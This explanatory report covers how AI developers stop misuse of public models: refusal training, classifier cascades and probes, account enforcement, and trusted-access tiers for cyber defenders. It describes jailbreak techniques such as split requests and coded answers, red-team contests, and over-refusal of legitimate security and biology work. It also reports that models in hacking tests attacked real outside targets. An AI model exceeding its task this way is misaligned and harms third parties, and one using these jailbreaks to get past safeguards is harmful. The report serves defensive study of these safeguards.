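# Safeguards against the misuse of public AI models, and how developers share information when safeguards fail

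## What counts as misuse of a public AI model, and where can it be stopped?

Misuse of an AI model means a person using it to cause harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers offer their most capable models to the public through apps and paid interfaces, and some of the people who sign up want help with a crime. Developers respond with safeguards, which are any technical or organisational measures to prevent, detect or limit misuse. Examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with software, checking users' identities and banning accounts.

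Much misuse is ordinary crime that AI makes easier. Criminals use AI-generated text, audio, images and video for scams, fraud, blackmail and defamation, and they generate sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's digest of a review by international experts. However, developers build their strongest safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

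A model can also do harm that nobody intends. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software supplied to them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in set-ups where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accordingly treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to the same damage.

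Bans and identity checks work only against people. If a model oversteps its instructions, the developer needs to train it better and monitor whether its actions match what the user asked for. This report is about misuse, but a model's hacking skill makes both misuse and overstepping more dangerous.

An imaginary library chatbot with one rule, never to reveal how a novel ends, can illustrate the remaining terms. A reader asks it for a quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key, and learns the ending from the answers. The reader has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the quiz trick works for nearly every novel in the catalogue, it is a universal jailbreak. In practice, the term means a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a whole area, such as biology. If the chatbot refuses to explain chess endgames, that is a false positive, a harmless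 request blocked by mistake. Red-teaming is when librarians pose as cunning readers to find such faults before the public does.

The ending is dual use because it is useful to both a reviewer and a prankster. Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow, so the prankster gains no uplift from the chatbot if a free encyclopedia already prints the plot.

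### Hosted and open-weight models

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The possible safeguards depend mostly on who has a copy of the weights.

A hosted model, often called a closed model, runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they have no access to the weights. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can record it, screen it and cut off the user's access. The developer may also be able to stop a jailbreak from working within a day of its discovery.

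Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own hardware and alter them. The developer therefore loses most of its power to stop misuse once the model is released. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, that the person running the model can switch off any monitoring software that came with it, and that the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies on other people's computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the risks cross borders and that a release is irreversible.

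*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that openness has benefits, including freer research and outside testing. Open-weight and hosted models also overlap. A company can host an open-weight model and screen its own customers, but its screening doesn't cover anyone who downloads the weights instead. Some developers of hosted models let customers retrain them, and AISI warns that this access creates additional weaknesses.

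### The path of a request through a hosted system

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for a program that breaks into a common type of office server through a flaw the manufacturer has already announced. The user may be a thief or a security tester hired by the server's owner, and either would type the same words.

A developer can first intervene when choosing training data, months before anyone types a request. Leaving out documents that teach break-ins should make the model less able to help with them. The staff who filter the data can inspect every document but know nothing about future users, so filtering limits the help available to security testers as much as to thieves. AISI reported early evidence that removing certain sources can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains harmless ones. It remained unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

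The developer then trains the model to refuse some requests and answer others. Its response can depend on everything in the current conversation, including the user's explanation of why they need the program. But the model cannot check whether that explanation is true, and it has no access to what the same person asked yesterday from another account.

Account checks supply some of the missing information. Users usually have to register before they can reach the model, and they may have to prove their identity or employer for sensitive work. Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that the developer blocks for the general public. The developer then knows who holds the account, but not what the holder intends or whether someone has stolen the login. OpenAI plans for stolen logins even among trusted users, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

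Automated screening begins when the request arrives. It uses classifiers, smaller systems that check requests, responses or the model's internal signals and flag dangerous ones. OpenAI runs a fast classifier to pick out conversations on biology, chemistry or hacking, and passes those to a slower model that judges the answer and can block it. In higher-risk settings, a further classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. Screening covers the full text of a conversation while there is still time to stop it. It can't detect what the user later does with the answer, and it can miss a harmful task that the user has split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts or products.

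Developers can connect separate requests by reviewing an account's activity later. If an account collects enough warnings, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human investigator. A month of attempts to chain break-in programs together is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single request for one. But by the time reviewers see that pattern, the user already has the model's answers. Reviewers may also be unable to tell which person made the requests, because many people use a model through another company's app and the developer sees only the app's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

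The last step is to act against the user. Short of a ban, OpenAI can put an account under extra monitoring, apply stricter blocking to it, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or remove the account's access to the most advanced biology and hacking capabilities. A developer can also refer a serious case to the police or warn other companies. At this stage the developer can use the account's history, but it cannot see where a banned person goes next. OpenAI describes enforcement against accounts as "a coarse tool", because valuable defensive work can trigger the same alerts as misuse.

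These points of intervention also affect one another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious set of refusals, which the company can switch on for accounts its monitoring has marked as high risk. The model might therefore refuse the thief with a suspicious history but answer the hired tester.

### Why developers concentrate on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons

Fraud and abusive images already do damage every day, but developers single out cyberattacks and CBRN weapons because one success could hurt a very large number of people, and because a lack of skill has so far kept most would-be attackers from trying. OpenAI plans against catastrophes such as self-spreading code aimed at widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses. If a model can supply the missing skill,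 more people will be able to attempt such attacks. In April, two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the newest models were becoming able to do work that once needed rare expertise.

The evidence that AI models can hack computer networks has quickly become stronger. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target. Its December 2025 report found that models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of one range but seldom managed the next two. A year later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a much harder exercise called Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the exercise in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes'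 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version from September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Those runs do not show that the model could break into a real company, because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the model can do without them, not what a member of the public could get it to do. A separate assessment of GPT-6 Astra by the security firm Irregular, which OpenAI published, suggests a similar limit. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and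 hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did get it to break into a hardened browser and operating system, and it is the first of the company's models to be rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Despite the remaining doubts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

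For biological weapons, the case rests more on precaution. OpenAI's working assumption is that beginners mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, such as the ability to see why an experiment has failed. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about faulty virology experiments, compared with an average of 22% for 36 expert virologists. On another test, about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below OpenAI's warning line of 54%. It crossed the warning line on three of four such tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and on none of the four tests of its ability to help an expert design something new. OpenAI therefore applies its "High" safeguards in biology and chemistry, and says that further laboratory studies could change the rating.

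All of these are written tests. AISI came somewhat closer to measuring uplift when it had non-experts write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan is still far from a finished weapon, but the experiment shows that models provided help that web searches did not.

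### Why one safeguard, or one careful developer, is not enough

No single safeguard is reliable. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Nine months later, OpenAI wrote in relation to GPT-6 Astra that universal jailbreaks likely still exist for any model of this kind. Making a safeguard stricter can also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also wrongly refused nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

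Developers therefore combine safeguards, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If refusal training and classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten, together they should miss only one in a hundred, provided their failures are independent. Jailbreaks that defeat both make the combined miss rate higher. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests.

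Stacking safeguards doesn't stop an attacker whom one model refuses from trying another. AISI found that basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some hosted systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Attackers can also use open-weight models. When AISI compared hacking ability, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra sometime between January and April 2027.

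Strong safeguards on the leading hosted models can still give defenders time to act. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can readily use it. During this period, software makers can fix flaws and governments can prepare. For hacking, the buffer is about half a year on present figures.

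## How do refusals and classifiers block dangerous requests?

Two safeguards can stop a dangerous request before the user gets an answer. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate classifier may block the exchange.

### Refusal training

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue any text it receives, including requests for instructions on making nerve gas. Refusal training comes afterwards. The developer gathers harmful and harmless requests, has the model respond, and grades the responses against a written policy. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded responses more likely. The harmless requests are as important as the harmful ones, because a model trained only on bioweapons questions might learn to refuse anything that mentions a virus.

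OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on biology examples from real conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two, built around scenarios of how someone might develop a weapon. For hacking, it added training environments where the model acts as an agent, running commands over many steps, because an agent's actions can do harm even when its written replies look innocent. OpenAI also had other AI models write jailbreaks and trained Astra to refuse them.

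In OpenAI's tests of the model alone, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safely handling the most severe biology requests, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower than Sol for answering harmless biology questions, at 0.978 compared with 0.989, so wrongful refusals roughly doubled, from about 1% to about 2%.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and a prompt that makes a forbidden request resemble a permitted one can bring it out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, many modelled on the most effective attacks then known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with refusal training but no classifiers, refused only 14% of the prompts.

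### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic trained from written rules. These rules form a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid content about purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would tend to treat the whole subject as dangerous.

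The researchers then turn the rules into examples. They use a language model with no refusal training, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful ones. The model writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases the examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless requests written by contractors, then train a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate fresh examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for real cases of misuse.

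The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the user's request and an output classifier that checked the model's answer. The input classifier also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer could get past the output classifier. Chatbot users see an answer appear word by word, so checking it only at the end would either delay the whole answer or let users see harmful text before the check. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

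Anthropic first tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. Each had ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew out answers to all ten. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some participants did extract harmful information. One apparent success came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

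Anthropic then trained a more lenient version of the classifiers and tested it on the 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

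Human attackers did better than the machine-written prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration favoured the attackers because an automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon-maker could learn only by testing it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have fixed them.

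### A cheaper system that checks both sides of the conversation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer. For example, a user of the imaginary library chatbot could ask it to call the murderer "the carrot". An output classifier that receives only the sentence "the carrot did it" has no information that would justify blocking it.

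Disguising requests in this way makes the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another, and the researchers worried that attackers would find methods that reduced accuracy even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request that produced it. It first examines the request alone, then re-examines the answer after each new batch of tokens. Because it sees the whole exchange, it can easily recognise the carrot. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and screening took 50% more compute.

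To reduce computing costs, the researchers used a cascade of classifiers. In the first version, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a better, more expensive one. The small classifier can be set to flag conversations more readily, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model produces each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into one score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion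 for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe is difficult because the label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for that shared opening towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger it.

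When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in the larger classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the conversation continues. The combination caught more jailbreaks than either part alone. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier tended to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, and layers of defence need that kind of independence.

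The researchers tested four designs in similar contests, using eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
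| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (final version) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the new system needs less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for a model like Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

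Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%, if the starting point is the new paper's repeat measurement of the older design. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87%, which starts from the 0.38% measured in the 2025 experiment. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month's trial on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

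The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. None of their methods got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the normal detail. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four serious jailbreaks, so the difference could still be partly luck. Contests for prize money may also not attract the most capable attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the contest found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

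### Why most blocked conversations are harmless

Serious misuse is so rare that even a classifier that seldom flags harmless conversations can block far more of them than harmful ones. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are real attempts to cause grave harm. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 54 blocked conversations would be harmful.

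The figure of 100 is invented, but the two rates are close to Anthropic's published results. Raising the detection rate to 99% would catch only four more harmful conversations. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would help much more, but would still leave about 500 wrong blocks, five for every correct one. A developer that banned every account its classifier flagged would remove thousands of innocent customers along with fewer than a hundred dangerous ones.

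Wrong blocks also affect some users much more than others. Hardly anyone who asks for help with a wedding speech will trigger a classifier for cyberattacks. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million conversations are about computer security and that all 5,000 wrong blocks occur in them. The chance of a wrong block is then 0.05% per conversation on average but 5% for conversations about security, so a busy security professional would be wrongly blocked every day or two.

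### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5, its first model of the powerful Mythos class for the general public, on June 9, 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were strong enough for such a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

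Anthropic sorts requests into four categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. In these categories, an exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and penetration testing means trying to break into one with its owner's permission.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
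| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

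Defenders also regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. High-risk dual use is the hardest category to police because the classifier cannot distinguish hired security testers from attackers.

Anthropic treated the search for software flaws as a special case. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, so Fable 5 could look for flaws that other models can find. The company tried to block only the discovery of flaws that those models can't find. That boundary should shift as competitors release more capable models.

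Anthropic's classifier has a "safety margin", which means it blocks even requests that are probably harmless unless they look very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also wrongly blocks more requests, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that after a jailbreak in June led to US export controls, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

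When a Fable 5 classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and hands the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. That model can still answer a student whose innocent question trips the classifier, and its weaker abilities limit the help an attacker can get. The hand-over makes each false positive less disruptive, which is part of why Anthropic can tolerate so many. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, but without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company walked back that policy a day after the launch, following complaints from researchers and developers.

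Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at first, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom.

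Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that hand-overs in biology had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology course, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests, but did not give a detection rate.

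Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, so requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under the old rules now go through. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus models. Anthropic and two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran further automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

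The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps the hand-over. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests about hacking go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology go to Opus 5. Businesses that connect to the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the hand-over themselves.

### The layers around GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's cascade starts with a probe that detects signs of a harmful exchange. OpenAI's two-step screening is similar, but it starts with a fast classifier that identifies only the subject of the exchange. A slower model then checks the response against a detailed list of threats.

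With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because the same idea produces different activation patterns in different models. A paused answer resumes if another check finds it harmless, so a false alarm at this stage only makes the user wait briefly.

The outer layers are stricter than the model's own refusals. For users without special clearance, they also block large-scale automated searches for software flaws and attempts to chain exploits together. In biology, they block some help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment with a respiratory virus.

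For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error are about three and five percentage points, so the gain is much too large to be chance. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. The improvement was greater in biology, where refusals in the "high risk" group rose from 5.8% to 97.3%.

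The earlier models' low scores need careful interpretation because OpenAI wrote the prompts specifically to defeat those models, which puts them at a disadvantage. It also switched off every outer safeguard for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5, at 59% against 57%, but most of the work on GPT-5.6 had gone into those outer safeguards. Astra's refusals, by contrast, improved greatly, while OpenAI found that the model judging the responses performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

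A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be weak protection by itself. If each attack of this strength had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures can alert OpenAI's reviewers to an account. The calculation still shows why OpenAI keeps the outer layers in place around a model that refuses so reliably.

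OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on September 22. Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber jailbreaks, and Luna refused 87.5%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. Both models use the safeguards from GPT-5.6.

### Complaints from security researchers

Within days of Fable 5's release, cybersecurity professionals complained that it would not help them. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that the system treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and handed the request to the weaker model, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The system seemed to him to react to keywords. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that Fable refused even to read a blog post if the subject was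 remotely connected with security, according to Сизов's *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's own categories support Suiche's complaint, since they list secure coding as a benign use. The guess about keywords is more doubtful, because the classifiers Anthropic has described learn from examples instead of searching for particular words. But if the safety margin were wide enough, the user would notice little difference, because few requests that mention security would look clearly safe.

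Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, that they were stricter than ideal, and that it would try to reduce false positives after the release. Suiche partly accepted this argument, telling TechCrunch that strict limits were understandable at such an early stage and would evolve, as AIChief reported. The changes in Fable 5.1 partly confirm that prediction, though penetration testers still get the weaker model.

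OpenAI gave a similar warning before it released Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and said they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra on its standard settings completed only 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the standard settings block defensive work too. For this reason OpenAI, like Anthropic, lets verified professionals apply for looser settings.

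## Who should get the capabilities that are blocked for everyone else?

Developers cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker by screening alone when both send the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request to fix the flaws, while a thief might send it with code copied from a company they plan to rob. To treat them differently, the developer needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

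Blocking a capability for everyone can hurt defenders during an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

### What OpenAI checks and what it unlocks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guidance for software developers, individuals can get access by verifying their identity on a website, and companies can ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who need still fewer restrictions can express interest in an invitation-only programme.

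In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and formal legal declarations by the user. These checks let OpenAI identify whom to hold responsible, and a dishonest applicant must do more to pass them than type a lie into a chat window.

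Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders. It offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer layer of cyber screening. Members can use them to look for flaws, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check that patches work. Sol itself still refuses some requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes such tasks. It adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to find unknown flaws and chain exploits together.

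OpenAI compared the tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and getting past login checks.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These rates measure how often a model responds, whether or not its work succeeds. Blue scores barely higher than standard access because Sol refuses nearly all of these requests even without outer screening. The test is therefore a poor guide to how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

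OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than the ordinary model, with little extra skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive and, at some tasks, more skilled, so a criminal who takes over a Red account now gains some skill as well as permission. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder more control. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but in OpenAI's own results, Sol did better at finding and writing up flaws and in the standard version of one exploit-building test.

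Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI's rules for the pilot prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In May OpenAI said its safeguards would also keep blocking trusted users who tried to steal passwords, hide inside a system, maintain access to it or attack systems belonging to others.

OpenAI was even more cautious with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features. OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

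### One task at three levels of access

A security team that hears of a new flaw needs to know whether its servers are exposed and whether a patch has worked. Exploiting the flaw is the most direct test. In May OpenAI used a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, to show how three levels of access worked. Those levels were forerunners of the current tiers.

With standard access to GPT-5.5, either a classifier blocked the request for an exploit or the model declined it and offered safer help, such as a program to check which version of the software a server runs. With trusted access, the same model built a small vulnerable server, wrote an exploit to run against it and documented both. A team could use the server and exploit to check that its patch makes the exploit fail.

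The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to plan a check without an exploit, covering only systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and used it to break into the local test server.

Nothing in that request showed that the user owned the website. OpenAI had vetted the account beforehand, which could establish who the user was and what work they did, but not whether they had permission to attack this site. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether the work is authorised. It now advises Daybreak customers to specify the permitted systems and to enforce those limits with technical permissions. This protects an honest customer if an agent strays beyond those systems, but a dishonest customer could list a victim's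 system as permitted.

In a second example, from August, OpenAI asked its models for a program that reads a browser's stored cookies on a Mac without triggering the usual security prompts. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so stealing them can give the same access as stealing a password. Sol refused with or without Blue access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, the newest Red model, complied. A hired tester could use such a program to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief could use the same program to steal the cookies.

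### Anthropic's narrower gate

OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 but withheld some of its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

A short list of organisations is easier to vet and watch than a large number of individual applicants, and it leaves attackers fewer accounts to steal. But a defender Anthropic does not select gets no access, whereas anyone can at least apply to OpenAI.

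The two companies' models are too close in ability to explain the difference in policy. Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) that GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in recent tests of finding and exploiting flaws. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, Glasswing's members seem to have had only a few weeks' head start over other vetted defenders.

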